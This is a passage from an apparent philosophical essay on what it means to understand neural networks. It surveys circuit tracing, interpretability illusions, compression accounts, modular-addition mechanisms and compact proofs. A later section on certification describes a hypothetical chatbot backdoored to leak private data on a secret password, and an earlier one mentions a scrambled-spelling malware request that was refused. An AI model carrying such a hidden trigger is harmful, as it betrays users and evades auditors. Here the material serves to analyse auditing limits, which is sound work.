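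The match does let researchers draw a complete graph of what contributed to the output. In one case, the model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" leading to features that promote their first letters, which together promote "DAG". A full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers remove the least influential parts. The smaller graph typically has about a tenth of the nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour.

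Ameisen and colleagues use interventions to test whether the original model works in the way the graph describes. They switch off a feature's contribution in the original model and check whether other features change as the graph predicts. The correlation between the predicted influence and the actual effect was 0.72. The local replacement model also predicted the effects of changes reasonably well one layer later, but the errors built up over further layers. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses about a model, but researchers still have to test the ones that matter to them.

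### What the graphs leave out

Some simplifications in these graphs resemble those in the gas law. For a prompt about capital cities, a version of the method that handles each layer separately found a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merges them into features in the first layer. The repetition probably doesn't matter to someone who wants to know why the model said "Denmark". But Ameisen and colleagues note that features for Copenhagen and Denmark may reinforce each other across layers in the original model, in which case the shorter graph would hide part of how the model works.

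Freezing attention can remove the mechanism that needs explaining. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later says "Aunt" again, induction heads lead the model to predict "Sally". The graph shows only that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, not why the model attended to that word rather than another. Attention is responsible for nearly all of this prediction, so a reader who treated its omission as one of Strevens's flags would be wrong to conclude that it makes no difference.

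Error terms have a similar effect when they are large. They influence other parts of the graph, but the graph doesn't show what causes them. When someone used scrambled spelling and erratic capitals to ask a model for malware, the model refused. Almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace what had caused the refusal.

The method therefore works much better on some prompts than others. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports that the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only part of what the model was doing.

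Other groups have since taken up the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made it available for models with public weights, and describes the graphs as partially revealing a model's steps. The software library in *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) works with models of up to 14 billion parameters. According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended the work. The method is therefore usable outside the company that invented it, though it may still miss most of what happens on many prompts.

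### Right on familiar inputs and wrong on new ones

A simplified model can match a network almost perfectly in ordinary tests and still mislead people about what the network will do next. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models on sequences of brackets. Each closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket still open, so after "( [", the "]" must come before the ")". The sequences used 20 types of bracket, and the training sequences had at most ten brackets open at once.

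The trained models handled new arrangements of brackets almost perfectly, and they were right about 75% of the time on sequences nested more deeply than any in training. Friedman and colleagues then simplified the part of each model that finds the matching bracket by keeping only the few directions in which its activity varied most. This is a common way to make a network's activity easy to plot and interpret.

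With just four directions, the simplified version made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar sequences, but on new ones it was often wrong where the original was right. Someone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated what the network had learned. The simplification seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether the number of open brackets was odd or even, and lost finer details that the network needed for new sequences.

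Another simplification had the opposite effect. The network normally spreads its attention over several brackets. Friedman and colleagues made it attend only to the highest-scoring bracket, which hardly changed its predictions on new arrangements or longer sequences. On deeper nesting, though, the simplified version did slightly better than the original, so people relying on it would expect too much of the network. When they are deciding whether the network is safe to use, that is more worrying than expecting too little.

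Similar problems appeared in larger models trained to complete Java code. Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention component at a time and found that the simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on languages the models had not seen, such as PHP. The worst case was repeating a word from earlier in the code, where simplifying a single component, apparently an induction head, reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on unseen languages. But agreement showed no clear drop on more deeply nested Java, so unfamiliar inputs do not always cause trouble. The models were also still small, and the size of the problem may differ in large ones.

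*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) suggests why these simplifications fail. In one small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one, keeping only the two directions with the most variation preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four. The network used both features, but the hard one accounted for less of the variation in its activity. Researchers who keep only the directions with the most variation assume that the others matter little, which was false here.

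### Knowing where a model stops holding

A useful falsehood becomes harmful when people rely on it outside the range where it works, so they need to know roughly where that range ends. Physicists know roughly where the ideal gas law stops working. For the linear equation near (2, 3), the error at every point is exactly (x − 2)(y − 3).

Nobody has a formula like this for the simplified model of a large network. Researchers can compare the two on inputs unlike those used to build the simplified model, as Friedman and colleagues recommend, but such tests cover only the differences researchers think of. The attention simplification passed tests with new arrangements and longer sequences, and only tests with deeper nesting revealed the problem.

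A method's output can sometimes reveal a problem. LIME's output shows when it has not found a linear equation that fits well, and large error terms in a circuit graph indicate that the transcoder has missed something. The absence of these signs is less informative because, as Ameisen and colleagues point out, a transcoder could reproduce a model's activity perfectly on familiar text and still compute something different on other inputs.

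As Linnemann and Michels argued, a model's user must also know its limits. Sullivan observes that the gas law succeeds partly because its users know enough physics to see where it idealises, whereas many people who receive explanations from AI systems know very little about how those systems work. Showing them the model may not be enough, since people who could read a model's whole equation for flat prices still followed its absurd estimate for an unusual flat.

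How wide the range needs to be depends on what people want to do. A loan applicant who knows that a LIME report covers only small changes can use it to decide whether to pay off a small debt before applying again. If the same applicant is about to double their income and take on a mortgage, the report may be as wrong as the linear equation at (5, 5), and they need to know to ask for a new one.

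## Understanding as compression

A clerk who memorizes a table of a chatbot's responses can answer any question in the table, but has to remember each answer separately. Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression* (2019), argues that people who understand something can remember much less, because they hold a compact representation, or kernel, from which they generate the information they need. On this account, the small size of a simplified model is part of what makes the model a source of understanding.

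### A kernel and a way to unpack it

A logic student who has just crammed for an exam may be able to recite a proof that the teacher could not. Wilkenfeld describes a fellow graduate student who memorised a whole proof so that he could write it out quickly, but who would have been stuck if he had forgotten one step in the middle. A logician remembers the plan of the proof and the rules of the system, and works out the steps from those.

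Under Wilkenfeld's definition, one person understands a thing better than another, in a given context, to the extent that the first can generate more information of a useful kind from a shorter, accurate description. The first person also needs some idea of which information is useful. The definition doesn't restrict how anyone acquired the description, so Wilkenfeld accepts that a person can come to understand something by luck.

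One objection is that people can understand something without having any compressed information to unpack. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter understands why her father is late when he tells her that a meeting ran long. Wilkenfeld replies that his daughter has some understanding, but his wife has more because she can work out what probably happened in the meeting and how he felt about it. An auditor who knows only that a feature for explosives caused a model's refusal is in much the same position as the daughter.

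On this account, memorising something is compatible with understanding it. Someone who knows the multiplication table by heart can also understand multiplication, if they could rebuild the table by repeated addition. Using a calculator is fine too, as long as the person knows roughly what result to expect. But a person who only knows which button starts a program gets little credit for understanding its output, so the clerk who relies on a second network to forecast the chatbot does not count as understanding it.

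### Counting the exceptions

To measure how compact a description is, Wilkenfeld borrows an idea from information theory called minimum description length. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, write the quantity as:

L(M) + L(D|M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to write down a model. L(D|M) is the number of bits needed to record the data for someone who already has the model, so it covers whatever the model fails to predict. A model compresses the data if L(M) + L(D|M) is smaller than the number of bits needed to write out the data in full.

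Suppose an auditor records whether a chatbot refused each of 1,000 prompts. With one bit per prompt, the full record takes 1,000 bits. A rule such as "it refuses if the prompt mentions explosives" might take 200 bits to write down and be wrong about ten prompts. Identifying one prompt among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so listing the exceptions adds about 100 bits, for a total of about 300. A more complicated rule with no exceptions might take 600 bits, which still compresses the record, but less than the simpler rule with its exceptions.

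A rule that fits the old data well can also predict new cases badly. Wilkenfeld discusses 22 data points that roughly follow a simple curve, with some random error. A much more complicated curve could pass closer to the points, but it would treat the error as part of the pattern and predict new points worse. Wilkenfeld concedes that for someone who cares only about these 22 points, the complicated curve gives more understanding. Queloz and Beckmann avoid this result by making the goal a short description of future data and using past data only as a guide to it. That goal suits an auditor, who mostly cares about prompts nobody has sent yet.

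### Kepler and the stenographer

Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's astronomical observations to three laws. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a stenographer who rewrites Brahe's records in shorthand. Both have compressed the data, but only Kepler can predict where Venus will be next month.

Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression is only the "shadow" of understanding. Understanding a domain means having a mental model of how its parts relate, which makes it possible to predict and compress data about the domain. The stenographer has also found a pattern, but only in Brahe's notation. Similarly, a program that shrinks the file containing a network's weights exploits regularities in the numbers but does not explain why the chatbot refused.

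Wilkenfeld could mostly agree, since shorthand generates no new information of the kind an astronomer needs. The two accounts are therefore more similar than their slogans. Both need a criterion for which information matters, and the length of a description cannot provide one.

Queloz and Beckmann also ask why human understanding is so compressed. They argue that we use the concept of understanding to find people we can trust and learn from. A person's model has to predict well and be small enough to remember and think with. The person also has to be able to show others that they understand, and to teach them, which favours a few clear principles. A neural network trained only to predict does not face these social demands, so one would expect it to have what Queloz and Beckmann call "opaque understanding", in which good predictions come from a model too complicated to communicate.

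This is a plausible account of why people like short explanations, though limited memory alone might explain much of the preference. It also gives no reason to expect that a given network has a short explanation.

### Judging explanations of networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, apply similar ideas to mechanistic interpretability. They collect "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science, which are qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true. These include accuracy, simplicity, fruitfulness (success with data not used to develop the explanation), and unification (explaining several things together).

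Another virtue of an explanation is being hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an example from the physicist David Deutsch. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter misses her daughter, who has to visit Hades every year. One could replace every character in the story and still predict one winter a year. An explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis can't be altered this way, and it also accounts for Australia having summer when Greece has winter.

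By these standards, the engineer's complete record of a network's calculations is a poor explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider it a valid and perfectly accurate explanation, but it compresses nothing and makes no new predictions. It is also easy to vary, since a small change to a single weight usually doesn't affect the network's performance.

They distinguish three measures of simplicity, which can rank explanations differently: the number of things an explanation mentions, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. The choice of measure matters for the features that sparse autoencoders find. Researchers usually count how many features are active at once. If a feature for explosives splits into features for dynamite, fireworks and so on, this count may stay low while the full list of features grows. In earlier work, Ayonrinde and others found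 that measuring description length instead discouraged unwanted splitting and gave a principled way to choose the number of features.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate four kinds of method. Sorting a network's inputs into clusters is simple but does not identify causes. Sparse autoencoders can find features that hardly affect the output. Circuit research tests causes, but mostly studies one behaviour at a time and seldom looks for general laws. They think the most promising method turns an explanation into a mathematical proof. The ratings are their own judgements, guided by a rubric, so other researchers might well rate the methods differently.

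### Adding with waves

The best-known example of a compact explanation of a network concerns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Addition modulo 113 uses the numbers 0 to 112 and returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. A full table of answers to the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums would take about 87,000 bits, but the rule can be stated in one sentence.

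Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 30% of these sums. It learned to answer nearly all the others correctly. The network does not add and then subtract 113. It turns each number into waves, using five frequencies:

w = 2πk/113, where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52

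For each frequency, the network does roughly the following with two numbers, a and b:

1. It converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb). This amounts to placing each number on a circle.
2. It combines these values to get the cosine and sine of the sum, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
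3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

It then adds up the results for the five frequencies and outputs the answer with the highest total.

The method works because a cosine reaches its maximum of 1 after any whole number of turns. For 100 + 50, the right answer is c = 37, so a + b − c is 113, and w × 113 is exactly k turns for every frequency. Other answers do worse, at least when all the waves are used together. The table gives each wave the same weight, which is only roughly true of the network:

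| Possible answer to 100 + 50 | Score from the k = 14 wave alone | Total from all five waves |
|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.0 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −2.0 |
| 45 | 0.998 | 1.4 |

With one wave, 45 is almost as good as the right answer, so a little noise could put it ahead, but with five waves it is far behind.

Nanda and colleagues have good evidence that the network works this way. The weights that turn its inputs into activity contain only six frequencies of significant size, and the later parts of the network use five of them. Of the 512 units in its middle layer, 433 closely follow a simple formula with a single frequency. The sum of the waves at the five frequencies accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores.

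They also tested this by removing frequencies from the output scores. The network got clearly worse when they removed any one of the five, but its error fell by 70% when they removed everything else. This is hard to explain unless the network uses waves at those five frequencies to compute its answers and the rest is mostly noise.

The explanation was also fruitful, in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, because it revealed something about training that the network's accuracy did not. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on all other sums for thousands of rounds of training, then improved quite suddenly. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the wave method had been growing gradually before the jump, which came while the network was getting rid of what it had memorised.

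*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues showed which waves the middle layer produces but not how its units produce them. A list of what the layer does for every input would be no shorter than the behaviour it describes, so it would compress nothing.

### Another way to add on a circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks trained on this task can learn different methods. They trained networks to add modulo 59. A network with a standard attention mechanism learned the method that Nanda and colleagues had discovered, which the paper calls the Clock. A network with fixed attention, which did not depend on the input, learned a different method, the Pizza.

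Both methods start by placing a and b on a circle. The Clock adds their angles, which requires multiplying values together. The Pizza finds the point halfway between a and b, then works out which slice of the circle that point falls in. For one frequency, their scores for an answer c are:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The additional factor is the distance from the halfway point to the centre of the circle. If a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, the halfway point is close to the centre and every answer gets a score near zero. The network then has trouble telling the answers apart, a weakness the Clock does not have.

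Zhong and colleagues tested this by restricting the networks to some of their circles. With only one circle, the fixed-attention network got 32.8% of sums right and failed completely for certain differences between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, while the standard network got them all right. The Pizza formula also accounted for about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores on each circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

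Many networks used neither method. Of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly, only about a third placed the numbers on circles, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out in detail what the others did. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one more abstract algorithm. If so, one description covers more networks, but it leaves out the difference that explains why the Pizza, unlike the Clock, fails when a and b are opposite each other on the circle.

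The rule "add, and subtract 113 if the total is too large" compresses the table of answers far better than any formula with waves. If the answers were the only data, this rule would be the best explanation of the network, and nobody would learn anything by looking inside. But an explanation of the network also has to compress facts about its internal activity and what happens when researchers intervene. The rule doesn't cover these facts, and the Clock and Pizza algorithms make different predictions about them.

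### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter test, which uses an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A better explanation should give a shorter proof or a bound closer to the true accuracy.

In one study, researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick out the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average, and they all worked in much the same way. Each network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it, and copies what it attends to. The order of the four numbers hardly matters.

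A proof combines a program that calculates a number from a network's weights with a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design, the number is never higher than the true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network therefore gives a guaranteed minimum for that network's accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by how much calculation the program needs.

They compared 102 proof strategies, which fall into three main groups. The table gives an example of each:

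| Proof | What it uses | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the inside of the network | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The separate paths through the network, and the fact that order hardly matters | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | More of the explanation of how the network attends and copies | 2 million | 70.2% |

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ (nearly 17 million) inputs. The cubic proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers and uses those results to cover the rest. It takes about four million times less computation, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

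The sub-cubic proof is shorter again, but its guarantee is much weaker. The network is right more than 70% of the time, but the guarantee has to hold even if whatever the explanation leaves out does as much harm as it possibly could. When Gross and colleagues removed one of the parts that depend on the order of the numbers, accuracy barely changed. In an ordinary experiment, that would be a good reason to ignore the part. To ignore it in a proof, they would first have to show that it is harmless on every input. When several such parts feed into one another, the worst case quickly becomes far worse than anything the network does.

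The results support the link between explanation and proof, though not perfectly. Shorter proofs generally used more of the explanation. Gross and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that more faithful explanations give tighter guarantees for proofs of similar length. Removing a small piece of analysis from the sub-cubic proofs left the amount of calculation about the same but lowered the guaranteed accuracy to 34.9%.

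Researchers have since extended the method to modular addition and related operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that these proofs gave useful guarantees and that more detailed explanations gave better ones. The main obstacle for larger models is that people have had to write the proofs by hand. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) automates a different kind of guarantee. Its algorithms find circuits in image networks that provably agree with the full network throughout a range of inputs.

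A compact proof, like a high score on swaps, does not show that anyone has grasped the explanation. The number of calculations a computer needs is also a poor guide to how hard an idea is for a person to understand.

### Short descriptions that do not help

Logicians can replace "and", "or", "not" and the other usual connectives with a single symbol, the Sheffer stroke, where A ↑ B means "not both A and B". They can also derive all of standard propositional logic from one axiom written with it. But with only this connective, "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), and longer statements soon become very hard to read.

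Wilkenfeld thinks most people could only memorise such a system, because they could not unpack it. Queloz and Beckmann add that reducing the number of symbols is counterproductive for everyday reasoning, because it makes every statement longer. But they think the reduction is a real insight for someone who studies the structure of logic itself.

Whether the wave formula provides understanding depends on the reader in the same way. A reader who doesn't know trigonometry can recite the formula but can't see from it why the right answer gets the highest score. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow for this by measuring an explanation's length relative to background theory. They also suggest that people should be able to consult one part of an explanation without unpacking the whole, since a tightly compressed explanation is little use if every small question takes hours of calculation.

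The training code for a network is a harder case. For the modular addition network, the code, its settings and the seed for the random starting weights might fit on a few pages. If the calculation is exactly repeatable, running the code recreates every weight, so those pages may well be the shortest complete description of the network in bits. But nobody could learn from them that the network adds with waves.

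Wilkenfeld can reply that the computer does the unpacking here, so the person gets no credit for the result. This is a good reply, but it means that brevity counts only in a form that people can reason with. The account then depends largely on the ability to reason from the description, as Hills's and de Regt's accounts do. Compression adds an explanation of why a memorised table falls short, even when the table is complete and the person never makes a mistake.

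### Parts with no short description

Some parts of a network may have no short description. A language model that can name the capital of every country has to store the pairs, because no rule leads from "Burkina Faso" to "Ouagadougou". Any full description of what the model has stored must list every pair.

Researchers can still understand that part of the model. Someone who has a short description of how the model looks up a capital, and who knows that the stored pairs follow no pattern, understands this part quite well without remembering a single capital. Unexplained activity is more of a problem, because nobody knows whether it is a list, an undiscovered mechanism or noise. In the modular addition network, 79 of the 512 units in the middle layer do not closely follow the formula for a single frequency. The interventions suggest that this hardly matters there, but that network has few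 enough possible inputs for researchers to check them all.

Queloz and Beckmann let the balance between simplicity and accuracy vary with the subject. A physicist looking for a general law may have reason to give simplicity a lot of weight, while an ethnographer studying one culture may give it less. Nobody knows yet how much weight a person studying a large language model should give it.

All exceptions also count equally toward description length. In the auditor's record of 1,000 prompts, each prompt that the rule got wrong added about 10 bits. A request for bomb-making instructions that the chatbot answered would add as many bits as a harmless question about fireworks that it refused.

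## Whether understanding requires surveying every mechanism

A short rule may explain a chatbot's refusals with a few exceptions, and an auditor may decide the exceptions are not worth explaining. Whether the auditor then understands the chatbot depends on how much a person can leave unexplained and still understand it.

On the completeness view, a person understands a network only after examining every one of its mechanisms and keeping them all in mind together. On the sufficiency view, a person understands a network once they grasp it well enough to predict its behaviour and intervene on it for the purpose at hand, even if they have never examined most of its parts. Both sides can agree that a complete survey would improve anyone's understanding, but they disagree about whether someone who has not made one understands the network at all. A more modest version of the completeness view is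 only that some facts about a network cannot be known without a complete survey.

Taken literally, the completeness view implies that nobody understands any large network. A person who read one weight a second without a break would need nearly 3,200 years to read 100 billion. A computer is much faster, but it is doubtful whether a person who relied on one would have surveyed the weights. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that people cannot survey the steps of a computer-assisted proof, and Paul Teller replied that they can, with the computer's help. Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, thinks that any understanding gained this way, strictly speaking, belongs to the person and the computer together, whereas we usually want to know what people understand on their own.

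### Distance from the ideal

Kelp (2017), in *Towards a Knowledge-Based Account of Understanding*, defines maximal understanding of something as fully comprehensive and maximally well-connected knowledge of it. This seems to be the ideal that a completeness theorist has in mind. Comprehensive knowledge is not enough, because someone could learn each fact from a different informant and never put them together. The person's beliefs must also be based on one another in a way that reflects what explains what and what is evidence for what.

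The further someone falls short of this ideal, the less they understand the thing. Kelp gives no general way to measure the distance, but does give a rule for one kind of case. If Ana knows everything that Ben knows about a network, has made all the same connections and knows something more, then Ana understands it better. The rule doesn't settle who understands the network better if Ana knows a little about every layer and Ben knows a great deal about refusals.

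Understanding depends on more than how much of the subject a person's beliefs cover. Kelp imagines a sect leader who makes up a biological theory that happens to contain exactly the same beliefs as one a biologist reached through careful research. The biologist understands the phenomenon better, because many of the sect leader's beliefs are not knowledge. By the same reasoning, a list of every mechanism in a network would give a reader little understanding if an AI system had made it up, even if the list happened to be right.

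Despite this demanding ideal, Kelp allows for ordinary understanding without a complete survey. We can truly say that someone understands a thing if they are close enough to the ideal to succeed at whatever tasks the context calls for, supposing they also had the necessary skills. Teachers discussing a recent exam can truly say that an eight-year-old understands human evolution, while a committee choosing a professor of biology can truly say that the same child, knowing the same facts, does not. The committee needs someone who knows far more.

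Simplified models can also bring a person closer to ideal understanding. Kelp points out that people can know what the ideal gas law says, how real gases approximate it and where it fails.

In *Explicating objectual understanding* (2019), Baumberger also lets context set the threshold for understanding. To understand a subject, people must be sufficiently committed to a theory of it. They understand it better when they can do more with the theory, when the theory fits the facts better, and when they have better reasons for accepting it. Dellsén's definition similarly requires only a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model.

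On accounts that make the knowledge needed for understanding depend on the task, an auditor who has to predict how a chatbot will answer questions about fireworks might understand it well enough after studying a single feature. But these accounts don't limit how much knowledge a task can require, so a very demanding task could still require knowledge of the whole network.

### Learning from a network without reading it

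Scientists already use networks whose mechanisms nobody has surveyed. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) argues that not knowing how a network works need not limit what scientists understand about the world through it. Sullivan argues that the main limit is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

Sullivan begins with a much simpler model, Thomas Schelling's 1971 simulation of a neighbourhood, which anyone can run with two types of coin on a checkerboard. If fewer than 30% of a coin's neighbours are of its own type, the coin moves to the nearest empty space. The board ends up segregated, which suggests that fairly mild preferences could segregate a city. People can learn this without knowing where a particular coin moved or which programming language a later version used. But the model could not explain segregation in real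 cities until researchers found some evidence, years later, that such preferences do affect where people live.

Networks hide more of their workings than Schelling's model does. Even so, modellers know how they trained and tested a network, and they can find out roughly which parts of an input it relies on. Sullivan thinks this is enough to make understanding possible, and compares three networks that are equally opaque:

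- One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. Doctors already had extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy.
- Deep Patient predicts diseases from medical records, but it did unexpectedly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.
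- The third predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. It relies partly on grooming and on how people pose for such photographs, so it cannot explain the origins of sexual orientation.

Since the networks are equally opaque, Sullivan concludes that the difference in understanding comes from the evidence. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) also argues that scientists can gain justified insights by interpreting a model and testing the results, without complete mechanical transparency.

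This does not directly support the sufficiency view about networks themselves, because Sullivan accepts that the same ignorance can prevent people from understanding how the network works.

Räz and Beisbart replied to Sullivan that it matters which kind of understanding we mean. Beisbart recalls their complaint that Sullivan's examples do not explain how things come about, which understanding-why requires. They also rejected Sullivan's comparison of neural networks with a program that calculates factorials. A climate scientist can use such a program without knowing how it works because anyone can state what it calculates, but nobody can do this for a network that recognises handwritten digits. Listing the right answers would mean classifying all 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels.

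Räz and Beisbart also denied that ignorance of the network and link uncertainty are separate problems. If scientists do not know which features a network uses, its predictions may be right for the wrong reasons. Identifying those features would teach them about both the network and its connection to the world. This seems right, although scientists would need to know only the features that matter to the prediction, not every mechanism.

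### Explanations inside the network

Beisbart's later position is more conciliatory. If a network correctly predicts a thunderstorm, a scientist who wants to understand from this why the storm happened needs a correct explanation, good reason to accept it and the ability to reason with it. The network may contain an explanation, but the scientist usually cannot tell whether it does. Researchers once recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on planetary orbits, but they had built two of Newton's laws of motion into their method, so Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out".

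Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more optimistic. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they argue that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. Beisbart could accept this as a reason to look inside a network, but the scientist would still have to find the explanation before understanding the storm.

Beisbart also accepts that scientists can learn about causes by running a model many times. Knüsel and Baumberger ran a machine-learning model of the climate with and without the effect of human greenhouse-gas emissions, and it reproduced the observed warming only when that effect was included. Scientists can draw conclusions from such a comparison without knowing in detail how the model works internally. But they need to know that the model gets the relevant correlations right and that the data leave out no important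 cause, and they cannot learn either of these by running the model.

Even a complete survey of a network's mechanisms would not explain how the world works. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that tests of reliability compare a network's predictions with actual outcomes, and tests of faithfulness compare an explanation with the network. Neither kind of test compares how the network works with how the world works. A detailed circuit diagram has the same limitation as a heatmap, because it adds detail only about the network.

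Some networks that detected a respiratory infection from chest X-rays relied partly on the markers that label left and right. The markers were useful only because the images of infected and healthy people came from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. Someone could accurately explain that the networks used the markers, but recognising this as a fault took knowledge of radiology and of where the images came from.

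Oh and Jin argue that this gap would remain even if the predictions were perfect. Two networks could both predict a system's behaviour correctly in every case while only one worked the way the system does. A scientist who studied that network would form true beliefs about the system, but only by luck, since a scientist who studied the other would have equally good evidence for false beliefs.

### Whether complexity can prevent explanation

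Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that added complexity can reduce our understanding of a phenomenon but never makes it less explainable. If they are right, a network's complexity does not make a complete explanation of it impossible in principle. On Hempel's deductive model, for example, replacing one law with a hundred that together imply it makes the deduction harder to follow, but it is still a deduction. They make the same argument for statistical, causal and mechanistic explanations.

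Páez replies that this claim is "either trivial or false" when applied to opaque networks. It is trivial if an explanation is just whatever produced the output, since something always did, and false if the claim means that somebody can always give a true account of what did. One of Páez's reasons is that Hempel required laws to be general, whereas a list of weights describes a single artefact.

Prasetya (2022) adds that networks are not explainable under a fifth account, in which explaining means unifying different phenomena. In Erasmus and Brunet's summary of the objection, complexity does undermine explanations of this kind. A list of billions of weights does not reduce the number of facts that people must accept without explanation.

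The dispute matters more for how we use the word "explanation" than for understanding, because a full list of weights may not help the engineer understand a model's refusal, whatever we call the list. Páez quotes Cynthia Rudin, who observes that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model. A sensible completeness requirement must therefore ask for every mechanism to be described simply enough for a person to follow, without asking for every detail.

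In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, Sarkar suspects that explanations may never catch up with model complexity, but thinks this is less of a problem than it seems. Models can be useful even when both the model and its explanation are incorrect. That is true for many purposes, but others leave much less room for error.

### Showing that nothing in a network does something

An auditor who wants to show that some part of a chatbot makes it refuse questions about explosives may need only one well-designed intervention. It is much harder to show that no part of the chatbot makes it give worse security advice to journalists, because that claim covers the whole network and a single unexamined part could make it false.

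People often want assurances of this kind. A company may want to know that a model has no hidden aim, and a regulator may want to know that nothing in a hiring system responds to an applicant's sex.

An explanation that covers nearly everything may still not provide this assurance. Suppose a chatbot gets ten million requests a day, and an explanation correctly accounts for its responses to 99.9% of them. That leaves 10,000 responses a day without a correct explanation, or more than 3.6 million a year.

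The responses that the explanation doesn't cover could be dangerous. If ten of the chatbot's responses each day were dangerous, and danger were unrelated to coverage, a dangerous response would fall outside the explanation about once every 100 days. But all ten could fall outside it every day while the explanation still covered 99.9% of requests. There is some reason to fear this, because researchers usually develop explanations on common requests, where developers are more likely to have noticed and corrected dangerous behaviour.

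Omitting a dangerous mechanism might not even reduce an explanation's coverage. Suppose someone has trained the chatbot to reveal private data when a request contains a secret password of 12 lower-case letters and digits. On a day when nobody sends the password, an explanation that omits this mechanism could account for all ten million responses. There are about 4.7 × 10¹⁸ possible passwords, so testers who tried ten million a day would need more than a billion years to try them all.

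Testing can also miss mechanisms that arise by accident. Oh and Jin describe a network that diagnoses patients from how they are positioned for an X-ray instead of signs of disease. If position always matches illness among the patients available for testing, this network will make the same predictions as one that responds to the disease. An image of a sick patient in a healthy patient's position would reveal the difference, but researchers would have to know to produce one. An accurate account of how the network works could at least show them that it uses position.

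The best argument for completeness comes from certification, and it works even on an account like Kelp's. If the task is to certify that no part of a network does something, a person who would miss even one part that does it is not close enough to ideal understanding. An auditor could therefore understand a chatbot well enough to predict its answers about fireworks but not well enough to certify it.

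Still, the argument does not show that the auditor has to understand every mechanism. A librarian who wants to establish that no book in a library contains a map of Paris has to rule out every book but does not have to understand any of them. Similarly, an auditor needs a reason to rule out each part of the network, which may require much less than knowing what the part does.

### Choosing what to examine

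Examining only the relevant parts would save the auditor a lot of work, but it is hard to know which parts are relevant before knowing what is there. Someone checking an X-ray network would probably think of the lungs long before the letter in the corner of the image. Dellsén lets context decide what a model has to cover. This works well for a physician who already knows roughly which facts matter to medicine, but an auditor looking for unknown faults does not know in advance which facts will matter.

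Relevance can also depend on how parts combine, as with backup components, and testing combinations quickly comes to require a lot of computation. A network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three.

### Limiting what the unexplained parts can do

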